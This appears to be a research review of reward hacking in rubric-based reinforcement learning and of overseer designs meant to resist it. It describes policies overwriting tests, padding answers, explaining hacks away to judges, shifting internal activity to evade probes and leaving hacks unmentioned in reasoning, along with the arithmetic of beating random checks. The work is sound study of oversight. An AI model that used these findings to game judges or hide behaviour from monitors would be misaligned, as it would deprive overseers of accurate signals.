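In *RISE-RL*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained policies with RuscaRL on other data and tracked the reward over 500 steps. They show one run on writing with a 4-billion-parameter policy and one on chat with a 14-billion-parameter policy. In both, the reward was high while the criteria were in the prompt, dropped abruptly around step 100, when most of the criteria had been removed, and then partly recovered. The reward was still lower at the end of training than at the start.

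The drop is unsurprising because the policy wrote its early answers with the criteria in view, and Mahmoud and colleagues' results show how much that can raise a score. A policy could lose this advantage and still finish ahead of one that never saw the rubric. It is therefore fairer to compare the final policies on ordinary questions, and the studies' results on this comparison differ.

| Study and measure | Policy | Rubric hidden | Shown, then withdrawn |
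|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, HealthBench-500 | 7 billion | 52.0 | 56.4 |
| Hou and colleagues, average of eight benchmarks | 4 billion | 56.2 | 48.2 |
| Hou and colleagues, average of eight benchmarks | 14 billion | 67.2 | 58.9 |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, average of seven benchmarks | 4 billion | 45.6 | 45.2 |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, average of seven benchmarks | 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.8 |

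Differences in set-up may explain some of this. Hou and colleagues followed RuscaRL's published settings, which include a small KL penalty, but used no KL penalty when the rubric was hidden. They suggest that withdrawing the rubric causes lasting trouble, because GRPO first compares answers written with many criteria in view against answers written with few or none, and the policy then has to switch abruptly to a prompt that contains only the question.

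Their own method, RISE-RL, keeps the two kinds of answer apart:

1. The policy writes eight answers without help, and the judge grades them against the full rubric.
2. The procedure ranks the criteria by their weight multiplied by the number of answers that failed them, and selects up to five.
3. The policy sees these criteria and writes eight more answers.
4. The procedure keeps only the new answers that score above the average of the first eight.
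5. GRPO trains on the first eight answers as usual, while a separate term in the loss trains the policy to write the kept answers without the criteria. This term gives more weight to tokens that the policy would otherwise be unlikely to use.
6. After an early phase, steps 2 to 4 stop and ordinary training continues.

RISE-RL beat training with a hidden rubric by an average of 1.3 points for a policy with 4 billion parameters and 3.3 points for one with 14 billion. On health questions, the larger policy averaged 70.9 with the rubric hidden, 73.1 when the hints stopped at step 60, and 71.1 when they continued throughout training. On writing tasks, showing five failed criteria worked better than showing one, ten or all of them.

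Some of these benchmarks don't use rubrics. Among them, the larger policy gained 3.3 points on MedQA and 3.6 on a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares each answer with another model's and the scoring adjusts for style, it scored 58.0, compared with 49.9 for the policy that never saw the rubric. The smaller policy's Arena-Hard scores were almost equal, at 20.9 and 20.8. These results suggest that showing a policy what it missed can produce real improvement. However, step 4 selects answers with the same judge and rubric that provide the reward. If a hint leads the policy to a trick that fools the judge, the trick will pass the filter, and step 5 will give it extra weight because the policy would rarely have tried it without the hint.

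### Comments within a conversation

A RISE-RL hint resembles a judge's comment, since it depends on what the policy's own answers lacked. An older experiment, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), used actual comments but no training. It started with 23 college application essays written by people. A language model acting as judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. The same model, acting as author, then rewrote the essay, and the process ran for five rounds. Three people with a background in the humanities rated each version, and no rater saw two versions from the same sequence.

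With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's ratings rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where both the judge and the human raters saw steady improvement. For depth, detail and style, the human ratings levelled off after the first revision or declined in the later rounds. With GPT-4, the judge was also too generous, but by less, and the human ratings rose towards the end.

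In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the author and the judge always had the rubric, and the author always received the judge's comments, so the results don't show whether seeing the comments helped the author learn to please the judge. The researchers varied how many earlier rounds each of them could see. When both saw one earlier round, or both saw three, the judge's ratings diverged from the human ratings, and diverged more with three. When one saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

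The length of the history can't explain this pattern, because the gap appeared when the author and the judge both saw one round but not when one of them saw more. The researchers also had the same model rate each essay with the rubric but without the conversation, and those ratings stayed close to the human ones. The inflation seems to come from a shared history, which may lead the author and the judge to misread the rubric in the same ways. With only 23 essays per condition, the experiment could have missed a smaller gap. It gives developers a reason to have the judge score each draft without seeing earlier rounds, but it doesn't show whether the author would have done better without the rubric or the comments.

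### Training on critiques

Training a policy on comments could have a more lasting effect than showing them to it in a conversation. Song and colleagues' two methods and *Critique-GRPO*, introduced earlier, all use written critiques in training. Most of this work concerns reasoning, where a program or a known answer can confirm the result. It is good evidence that critiques help a policy learn, but poor evidence about gaming, because the reward is nearly a gold score. Song and colleagues' short stories would leave more room for gaming, but their score is itself a language model's opinion.

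*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests a related method in which one copy of the policy reads the rubric and another learns to match the first copy's word choices without seeing the rubric. No judge provides a reward. On medical questions, the score on the physicians' criteria, a separate measure of quality, fell from 54.1 to 41.7, while the rubric score fell slightly, from 26.6 to 25.6. So learning from a copy that had read the rubric did some harm even without a judge's reward. It did less harm than the rubric reward, but these runs also had a much lower limit on answer length, so the two results are not directly comparable.

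### The missing comparison

To find out whether disclosure increases gaming, a developer could train several copies of one policy with the same questions, judge and rubric. One copy would see only the questions, one would see the rubric throughout, one would see it only at first, and one would see the judge's comments on its earlier attempts. The developer would then test every copy on questions without the rubric or comments, and get gold scores from people or from a judge that uses criteria from outside the rubric.

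The experiment should compare the copies at equal proxy scores as well as at equal numbers of steps. Suppose the copy with the rubric reaches a proxy score of 80 in 100 steps, and the copy without it needs 300. At step 100, the copy with the rubric may seem to game the judge more only because it has learned faster. If its gold score is also lower when each copy reaches 80, disclosure has increased gaming as well as speeding up learning.

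Nobody appears to have run this whole comparison. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest. It compares hiding the rubric with RuscaRL, which shows the policy the rubric early in training and then withdraws it. Both methods used the same medical questions and training judge, and both were also scored on physicians' separate criteria. Both reached a rubric score of 32.1. On the physicians' criteria, the hidden-rubric policy scored 26.0 and the RuscaRL policy scored 26.7, so early disclosure made no visible difference to how much the policy ended up gaming the rubric.

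The study had three runs of each kind, and scores varied by more than 2 points between runs, so it could have missed a moderate effect. When the rubric was hidden, more than half of the policy's total decline came in the first 50 steps, so we can't tell from a final score whether disclosure sped up the decline. The rubric also disappeared early, so we can learn little from the results about a rubric that stays in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues kept the rubric in the prompt throughout training, but they had no gold score for the open-ended answers.

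Filling part of the gap would take little work. Mahmoud and colleagues already have 6,000 answers that their policies wrote with the rubric in view, and a panel of judges that can compare answers without a rubric. Having the panel compare these answers with ones that the same policies wrote without seeing the rubric would show whether a visible rubric makes answers better or only raises their scores.

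## Designs that hold up when the model knows them

Policies learn to exploit rubrics they have never seen, so a developer can't rely on secrecy alone. A developer can also try to build an overseer that a policy can't profitably game even when it knows how the overseer works. Economists call a rule incentive-compatible if an agent that knows the rule does best by doing what the designer wants.

Let S(a) be the average score that behaviour a earns, and c(a) its cost to the policy. An overseer is incentive-compatible if honest work h does at least as well as every other behaviour a that the policy could choose:

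S(h) − c(h) ≥ S(a) − c(a)

Whether a design holds up depends on the policy and the task as well as the overseer. If a policy can't solve a problem, an honest attempt gets almost no reward, so even a small chance of fooling the judge may have a higher expected reward.

### Checking answers at random

Suppose a cheap judge scores every answer, and the developer also runs an expensive check on some of them, such as a complete set of tests or a careful human reading. A hack that escapes detection earns g more than honest work, and a detected hack earns L less. If the chance of detection is p, hacking stops paying when

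p × L > (1 − p) × g, or equivalently p > g / (g + L)

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, p must exceed 0.2, the point at which the expected loss and the expected gain are both 0.8. With a penalty of 9, p needs to exceed only 0.1.

The chance of detection, p, is the share of answers the developer checks multiplied by the share of hacks a check catches. With a penalty of 4, p must exceed 0.2. Checking a quarter of all answers with a test that catches 90% of hacks gives p = 0.225, which is enough, but a test that catches 70% gives only 0.175. False alarms raise the minimum. If the developer wrongly penalises a share f of honest answers, honest work loses fL on average, and p must exceed (g + fL)/(g + L), which is 0.24 when f is 5%.

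The policy can know the penalty, the rate of checking and the test itself. It must not know which answers the developer will check, so the developer should choose them after the policy has written them.

Wong, Engels and Nanda make a similar calculation in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on coding problems that it could pass by overwriting the tests. Passing earned 3 points and code that compiled earned 0.5. For a monitor that was right 90% of the time and erred at random, they calculated an expected reward of 0.8 for hacking and about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

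A penalty of 3 reproduces these figures. A hack earns 3.5 one time in ten and 0.5 otherwise, which averages 0.8. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and loses an average of 0.3 to false alarms, so it averages about 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.25. If honest attempts succeeded only 20% of the time, they would also average 0.8, and the policy would gain nothing by being honest. The same monitor can therefore deter hacking on moderately hard problems but not on very hard ones.

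Easier problems reduced hacking in the experiments. Without a monitor, the policy learned to hack in all the runs on problems it initially solved 20% of the time, but in only 60% of the runs on problems it initially solved 49% of the time. The inequality can't explain this difference, because an unmonitored hack always earns more than an honest attempt. Wong and colleagues suggest that when honest attempts succeed often, training can reinforce those instead.

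### What a penalty can teach

The inequality compares hacking with honesty, but GRPO compares only the answers in a group. If every answer in the group is a hack, the update favours the hacks that the monitor didn't catch over those it did. When the developer checks answers at random, the two kinds don't otherwise differ, and the updates tend to cancel out over time. But if the monitor has a consistent blind spot, the uncaught hacks have something in common, and training reinforces it, so a penalty can teach the policy to hide its hacks better.

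Wong and colleagues tested this by comparing real monitors with simulated ones that made random errors. One kind of real monitor was a language model judge, and the other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activity. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher. Under the real judge, the policy increasingly gave explanations that made its hacks look legitimate.

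Some of this evasion also worked on other judges. In three runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% for three judges that were not used in training. A secret second judge may therefore offer less protection than developers hope.

Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking, but when the penalties were based on probes, they also led the policy to shift its internal activity further to avoid detection. In the harshest setting, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. Discarding the answers a probe flagged, instead of penalising them, prevented the shift, but the policy still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start.

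The policies in these runs learned about their monitors only through the reward. A description of the monitor might have helped them find its blind spots sooner, but a description of a truly random check would have given them nothing to exploit.

### Randomising the verdict

A designer can also randomise the verdict itself. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies public rules that give each set of features a probability of acceptance. If this probability rises slowly enough as the features improve, gaming them takes more effort than the added chance of acceptance is worth.

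In the earlier threshold example, acceptance is worth 2 and inflating a score costs 10 per unit. Suppose a lender publishes a probability of acceptance that is 0 up to a score of 0.4 and rises steadily to 1 at 0.6. Within that range, inflating a score by 0.1 raises an agent's chance by 50 percentage points, which is worth 1 and costs 1, so nobody gains by inflating.

This random rule misjudges 5% of all agents, split evenly between unqualified agents it accepts by chance and qualified agents it rejects. A published threshold of 0.7 does better when everyone can inflate. But when only unqualified agents inflate, even the best published threshold misjudges 20%, compared with 5% for the random rule.

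Braverman and Garg also measure efficiency, which they define as accuracy minus what qualified agents spend on changing their features, with acceptance worth 1. Under the threshold of 0.7, a fifth of the population are qualified agents who spend half the value of acceptance on average, so efficiency is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Under the random rule, it is 0.95. They prove that, under mild conditions on costs, the most efficient random rule is one under which nobody changes their features.

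However, the designer has a reason to break its promise. Once nobody inflates, a sharp threshold of 0.5 would classify everyone correctly. Braverman and Garg prove that this incentive exists whenever a random rule is more accurate than every fixed one. If agents expect the designer to break the promise, they will start inflating again. Braverman and Garg suggest adding noise to the information the designer receives, so that it lacks the detail it would need to apply a sharp threshold accurately. A developer might do this by letting the judge read only a random part of each answer.

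Randomising also works only if gaming is costly. If inflating apparent quality cost 1 per unit, the probability of acceptance could rise by only 0.5 over the whole range of quality. A rule whose acceptance probability rose from 0.25 to 0.75 would misjudge 37.5% of agents. For padding that costs a policy almost nothing, a random rule would have to be almost flat, and the policy would learn very little from it.

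Randomness has a different role when the designer is still learning. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, study a designer who draws a classifier at random each round and reveals it before the agent responds. They cite an earlier proof that hiding the draw is worse in this setting, because the designer may then keep making mistakes at a constant rate. Randomness here keeps an adversary from knowing which classifier the next agent will face, but it doesn't prevent gaming.

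The benefit of randomness fades over time. Hutton and colleagues prove that once more than about d × Δ² agents have arrived, randomness can't improve on the known lower bound for deterministic learners, which is roughly d × Δ mistakes. Here d is the Littlestone dimension and Δ is the largest number of manipulations open to any agent. With d = 3 and Δ = 5, the threshold is about 75 agents.

One of their algorithms occasionally accepts everybody. Agents then have no reason to change their features, so the designer sees their true features and can discard candidate rules that would have misjudged those agents. With 100 candidate rules and 1,000 agents, the algorithm would accept everybody about 7% of the time. A developer could copy this by announcing that some answers will get full marks regardless of content, but a model that pads its answers out of habit, without taking the announcement into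 account, would keep padding them.

### Scoring a random part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of a question's criteria at each training step, keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. This is meant to stop the policy from relying on any one criterion, such as "well-organized", which it could satisfy with the same template on every question.

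All 16 answers to a question are graded on the same selection of criteria, which the paper calls a mask. Without a shared mask, two identical answers could get different rewards. If both met criterion A and failed criterion B, one might be graded on A and get full marks while the other was graded on B and got zero. GRPO would then reinforce the first and discourage the second. A shared mask also gives every answer the same maximum score, so dividing by that maximum makes no difference after GRPO's normalisation.

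On average, dropout changes only the scale of an answer's lead over its group, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. It also adds noise, and the amount depends on how the lead is spread across criteria. Suppose one answer leads by 6 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of six. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 3 points. But the first lead is either 0 or 6, with a standard deviation of 3, while the second usually stays close to 3, with a standard deviation of about 1.2. Noise tends to slow learning, so dropout may slow the learning of a trick that satisfies one criterion more than it slows the learning of a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues treat this as intuition, not an established mechanism.

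They trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini gave the proxy scores, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the gold scores. Every 20 steps, both used the full rubrics to grade the policy's answers to questions from separate benchmarks. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, its gold score peaked near step 200 and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600. The table gives this model's peak gold scores and its average gold and proxy scores over steps 400 to 600.

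| Criteria dropped | Medical: peak gold | Medical: late gold | Medical: late proxy | Science: peak gold | Science: late gold | Science: late proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 68.5 | 67.5 | 50.4 | 87.6 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 67.9 | 69.4 | 56.8 | 86.7 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 68.5 | 69.8 | 57.4 | 86.9 |

The late proxy scores are almost the same in every row, so a developer who saw only those would not notice that dropout helped. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. With half the criteria dropped, the gold score on science questions still fell by 16.4 points from its peak. Dropping about 60% of them made the late medical score slightly worse than no dropout.

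The gains were mostly smaller for smaller models. The better of the two dropout rates raised the late gold score by 3.0 points on medical questions and 5.3 on science questions at 4 billion parameters, and by 1.7 and 3.4 points at 1.7 billion. Nearly all these figures come from single runs. Yang and colleagues repeated one, the 4-billion-parameter medical run with half the criteria dropped, and it scored 26.2 the first time and 23.1 the second, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The smaller gains could therefore be chance, though the 7-point gain on science questions is less likely to be.

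Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues so also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which raised the late gold score by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain came from the repeated medical runs, but when only the first run of each kind is compared, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

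The reported experiments don't include showing the policy its rubric, so these results concern what it learned from reward. A policy that knew all the criteria, but not which ones were masked, would still get more reward on average by using a template to satisfy "well-organized", so dropout isn't incentive-compatible. Dropout makes the trick slower to learn from reward, but a policy that read the rubric might not need to learn it that way.

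### Keeping a fixed rule vague

A simpler way to make agents uncertain is to use one fixed rule and describe it vaguely. Suppose the lender uses a threshold of 0.5 but announces only that it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If applicants consider every value in that range equally likely, they face the same odds as under the random rule, so nobody inflates. The lender then has an error rate of zero, compared with 5% under the random rule. But if applicants learn the threshold, the error rate rises to 20%, while the random rule's stays at 5% even when applicants know everything except the draw.

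Cohen and colleagues, who gave the earlier job interview example, prove a general version of this. If agents' beliefs are spread evenly over a range of thresholds at least as wide as the most they would inflate, nobody inflates. The range therefore needs to be wide where gaming is easy.

Uneven beliefs can help the designer too, but only if agents are mistaken. In another of their examples, quality is uniform between 0 and 2, and agents at 1.9 or above are qualified. Acceptance adds 1 to an agent's payoff, and each unit of inflation subtracts 1. The best published threshold is 2, but every agent above 1 gains by reaching it, so accuracy is only 55%. Suppose instead that the designer uses the same threshold but reveals only that it is either 1.8 or 2, and agents believe 1.8 is nine times as likely. An agent who can already reach 1.8 sees only a 10% chance of gaining anything by going on to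 2. That chance justifies the extra inflation only for agents above 1.9, so exactly the qualified agents pass, and accuracy is 100%.

The announcement is true, but it works by misleading people. The 45% of the population between 0.9 and 1.8 inflate to 1.8 and fail. If the designer used the rule again, agents who had heard about these failures would stop trusting the 1.8 figure. A policy in training would learn this even sooner, because answers that reached 1.8 would earn nothing.

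How much to disclose also depends on which kind of error matters more. When the threshold is at least as high as the true standard, full disclosure minimises wrongful rejections, because every qualified agent who can reach the threshold knows where it is. Revealing nothing never causes more wrongful acceptances than revealing everything, and sometimes causes fewer. A developer screening for dangerous behaviour might care more about wrongful acceptances, while one training a policy to be helpful might care more about rejecting good answers. Finding the best partial disclosure is computationally intractable for arbitrary beliefs, but Cohen and colleagues give an efficient method for evenly spread ones.

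Vagueness about weights has less effect on an agent that maximises its average score. Suppose, in the classroom example, a coin toss after the work is done decides whether the test or the homework counts. Ten hours of studying always earns 20, while ten hours of cheating on the test earns 30 if the test counts and nothing if the homework does. The averages are 20 and 15, the same as under published equal weights. The coin toss therefore halves the teacher's marking but doesn't change this agent's incentive. An agent that dislikes risk would have a further reason to study, but GRPO has no built-in penalty for risk.

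### Giving less weight to what is easy to fake

A designer who wants to publish the whole rule can choose weights that anticipate gaming. Suppose quality has a variance of 1, and the designer awards each agent b points per unit of a score that equals quality plus inflation. Agents inflate in proportion to b and to their own skill at gaming, which also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to quality. If everyone were equally skilled, the designer could subtract the same amount from every score. Because skills differ, the best it can do is subtract the average, and the mean squared error of its awards is

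(1 − b)² + b⁴

The first term is the cost of giving too little weight to quality, and the second is the cost of gaming.

| Weight b | How the designer chose it | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best if nobody games | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | Where repeated retraining settles | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | Best for publication | 0.29 |

As in the threshold example, retraining does not find the best rule to publish. If the published weight is 0.59, retraining on the resulting data would raise it to 0.74. The designer has to keep the weight at 0.59, just as it has to keep the random rule rather than replace it with a sharp threshold.

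The economists Frankel and Kartik show that unobserved differences in how hard people find gaming "muddle" the relationship between what people do and what they are like, which reduces the information available. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) discuss this work in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. They estimate how hard gaming is and choose each feature's weight accordingly.

They tested the idea with 1,557 people in Kenya, using a smartphone app that recorded how participants used their phones and paid them rewards. They modelled the app on digital lenders, which turn similar data into credit scores. The experiment had several parts:

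1. The researchers recorded ordinary phone use and trained rules to predict characteristics such as income and intelligence from it.
2. They paid randomly chosen participants to change particular behaviours, such as making more calls, and used the responses to estimate what each change cost. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls. Complex measures, such as how much call lengths varied, were harder to change than simple averages.
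3. They fitted standard rules, which ignored gaming, and robust rules, which predicted how people would respond and minimised the error after that response.
4. They offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. The amount that participants learned about the rule varied at random.

Revealing the rule reduced the performance of the standard rules by 23% on average, and that of the robust rules by about 8%. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that moving from secret rules to published ones would reduce performance by less than 8% in this setting, if the designer also switched to a robust rule.

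The first figure shows that disclosure harmed an overseer built for secrecy, and the second shows how much redesign recovered. People made these choices for real money, so this is stronger evidence than the simulated borrowers and spammers in other studies. But changing phone habits for a week takes effort, while a model can add headings with almost none, so redesigning a judge may recover less.

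A developer could use the same method to estimate how hard each feature is for a policy to adopt, rewarding one feature at a time and measuring how quickly it spreads. An earlier experiment did something similar with hidden bonuses for self-praise and blessings. The difficulty may change as training makes a new habit easy, so the developer would need to repeat the measurements.

### Handing criteria to a program

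Some criteria leave little room for gaming because a program can check them. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to questions about images. For a criterion with a definite answer, such as a time or a number, a language model copies the value from the policy's response, and a program compares it with the correct value. A judge assesses the remaining criteria.

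The language model that copies the value isn't shown the correct value, because it might then report it even when the policy never gave it. Neither the copying model nor the judge is shown the image, because either could use it to work out the answer itself. These restrictions limit what the overseer knows, so the policy can know all about them.

Yu and colleagues tested their grader on 1,000 deliberately bad answers. The table gives the percentage of criteria the grader wrongly credited on three kinds of answer.

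| Set-up | No final answer | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Grader sees the correct values and the image | 15.7 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No checking program | 15.1 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

All three set-ups were about 95% accurate on ordinary answers, so testing only on those would not have revealed these differences. The full method still credited 18% of criteria on answers written to fool it, partly because a language model has to find the value before the program can check it.

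Yu and colleagues also label some criteria essential and give the whole answer zero if it fails any of them, so a policy can't make up for such a failure with easy points elsewhere. But a mistake by the judge on an essential criterion then does more damage.

### Changing the criteria as the policy changes

The designs so far are attempts to anticipate gaming. A developer can instead watch for it and revise the rubric when it occurs. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, uses the term "error-inductive" for criteria that developers derive from past failures.

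Fan and Yoon (2026) designed the method in *MetaRubric* for judges that give credit for things an answer doesn't contain. In one example, a rubric requires the policy to ask where a patient lives. The policy only remarks that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit. To measure the problem, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited with meeting a criterion and deleted everything relevant to that criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 70%.

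Their method, MetaRubric, alternates between training the policy and revising the rubric:

1. The judge gives each criterion three scores, for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest of the three counts.
2. After a stage of training, the procedure raises the weight of the groups of criteria that the policy fails most often and lowers the others. Limits on these changes stop an optional criterion from outweighing an essential one.
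3. A language model proposes clearer wording for a criterion, such as replacing "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location".
4. The procedure accepts the new wording only if it brings the judge closer to a panel of reference judges on held-out answers, and if a separate review confirms that the requirement hasn't changed.

The new wording in step 3 does better on the cheapest-way test than the old wording, because the easiest way to satisfy it is to ask the question. A rubric revised in response to the policy's answers can drift towards whatever the policy already does, and step 4 guards against this.

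On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with MetaRubric reached 78.4% accuracy, up from 72.4% with GRPO and a fixed rubric. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 76.8%, up from 70.0%. These are real gains in accuracy, since the test doesn't use the rubric. But MetaRubric also changes the reward in other ways, including a separate score for whether a reader can recover key facts from the answer. When Fan and Yoon froze the criteria and weights but kept the other changes, the smaller model's score on a difficult medical benchmark fell by about 3 points, from 13.0. Each result comes from a single run.

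The final rubric was not enough by itself. When Fan and Yoon trained a new policy on it from the start, the score on that benchmark rose only from 8.8 to 9.0, while ordinary GRPO reached 10.6. They suggest the benefit comes from matching the rubric to the policy's current errors. If so, a leaked copy of an old rubric would be of little use to a policy, but the policy could still exploit the current rubric until the next revision.

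Revising a rubric can also make it worse. Yang and colleagues tested a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a policy's answers differ most. This method ended with a lower gold score than the unmodified rubric, perhaps because answers differ most on the criteria that the policy is just learning to game. MetaRubric responds to failures rather than differences between answers, and checks for missing content before giving credit. Like any overseer that developers keep retraining, it may also not converge.

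### What each design has to hide

The table lists what a policy could know under each design without defeating it, and what the developer must still keep from the policy.

| Design | What the policy can know | What must stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks | The test, how often it runs and the penalty | Which answers the developer will check |
| Random verdicts | The probability of acceptance for every answer | The result of each draw until the answer is final |
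| Rubric Dropout | That the criteria vary, and possibly what they are | Which criteria count at each step |
| Vague rule | The range in which the threshold lies | The threshold, and any verdicts that would reveal it |
| Partial disclosure | Selected true facts about the rule | The rest of the rule |
| Rule fitted for disclosure | Everything | Nothing |
| Criteria checked by a program | The criteria and how the program checks them | The correct answers |
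| Changing criteria | The current criteria, if the developer can revise them quickly | The held-out answers used to test revisions |

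## Legibility against robustness: what secrecy protects and what it costs

An overseer is legible if people can understand how it reaches its verdicts, and robust if its verdicts stay accurate when a policy tries to exploit it. Secrecy makes an overseer harder to correct, because people can correct it only if they can tell how it works, but a text that explains this may also help a policy game it. Even an overseer designed to be disclosed usually depends on some secret, such as which answers the developer will check. The policy also has to be legible to the overseer, and training can make it less so.

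### One text, two readers

The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used mostly gave points for including material. A doctor who knew nothing about machine learning could add up those points and predict, before any training, that the policy's answers would get longer. Written reasons make individual verdicts just as easy to check. If a judge writes that an answer asks where the patient lives when it doesn't, anyone who compares the two will see the mistake.

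A policy can use the same text to exploit the rubric rather than fix it. If the rubric never deducts points for irrelevant material, a doctor who notices will want to add a deduction, but a policy can add irrelevant material to its answers.

A bare reward model, which returns only a number, gives both of them much less information. Nobody can tell from a score of 7 whether the advice or the headings raised it. To find out, a developer has to change one feature at a time and compare scores, or train a policy and see what it learns to do. Baldo and colleagues discovered some of their reward model's preferences only after a policy had exploited them.

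But the lack of text hinders people more than it hinders the policy. A training run can use more than 100,000 scores, while a person auditing the same reward model might look at a few hundred. A developer who replaces a written rubric with a bare number therefore loses a lot of human scrutiny and only delays the gaming. The delay was very short for Wang's weakest judges, but much longer for some of the hidden bonuses.

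The developer could instead show the rubric to people but keep it out of the policy's prompt. This gets much of the benefit of scrutiny as long as the readers don't share the rubric. If it circulates more widely, people are likely to find more errors, but it is also more likely to end up in a later model's training text.

Written reasons can also give people false confidence. For *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic slipped hints about the answers into questions for its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the model changed its answer to match a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). That model was answering questions, but a judge is also a language model explaining its own output, and may leave things out in the same way. People who audit a judge should therefore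 test its reasons as well as read them, for example by padding an answer and seeing whether the score changes.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Cryptographers now state Kerckhoffs's principle as the rule that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. A system's design tends to leak because many people handle it, and replacing it takes a long time, while a key is short and easy to change. Publishing the design also lets friendly experts find its flaws before an enemy exploits them.

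An overseer's design consists of the rubric, the judge's prompt and the judge model. The key would be something small and replaceable, such as the choice of which answers to check. A developer who followed the principle would assume that the policy knew the rubric, and would not rely on hiding it. This assumption is sensible for an overseer used in training. Mahmoud and colleagues' policies never saw their rubrics during training, but with a strong judge they increasingly wrote as if they had.

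However, secrecy is more valuable for a judge than for a cipher. An attacker who knows the design of a good modern cipher with a 128-bit key must still find the right key among 2¹²⁸ possibilities, and nobody knows a practical shortcut. A judge is a statistical model that wrongly passes some bad answers, and because it has no secret key, a policy with a copy of the judge can search for those answers directly.

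Suppose a judge passes 5% of bad answers, and its errors on different drafts are independent. A policy that submits one bad answer without consulting the judge succeeds 5% of the time. With a private copy of the judge, it can keep writing drafts until one passes, which gives it a better than even chance of success within 14 drafts and a 99% chance within 90. If the developer improves the judge so that it passes only 1% of bad answers, the policy needs 69 drafts for an even chance. This fivefold improvement makes the search about five times longer, whereas adding ten bits to a cryptographic key makes an attacker's search 1,024 times longer.

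Retraining the judge won't remove every error. The developer may know about many of those that remain, and outside experts would want a list of them. Publishing that list would be a little like publishing a cipher with some of its keys. A policy that already exploits some of the errors might try the others on the list, as the model studied by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did.

Secrecy can protect a judge with known errors, but only while the policy can't query the judge. During training, the policy queries the judge every time its output is scored. Secrecy protects more when the overseer is a monitor that only keeps a log, or a test that the developer runs after training.

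### Reading the policy

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term monitorability for how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. They can examine its actions, outputs and other available evidence, according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026). With a reasoning model, the evidence can include the text it writes before answering. While AISI tested new models before release, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tracked the properties that monitoring relies on. They report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

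An overseer can cause this itself by penalising what the policy writes. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced Google's safety work on Gemini 4 Argon, and the details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The table gives the results that Cheng quotes from the report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

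| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A monitor that searched for hacking-related terms would have recorded a large improvement while hacking probably became more common. The figures in the last row are shares of the hacks, not of all answers. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there would be 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have increased from 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. This is a rough estimate, because features associated with hacking are not a count of hacks.

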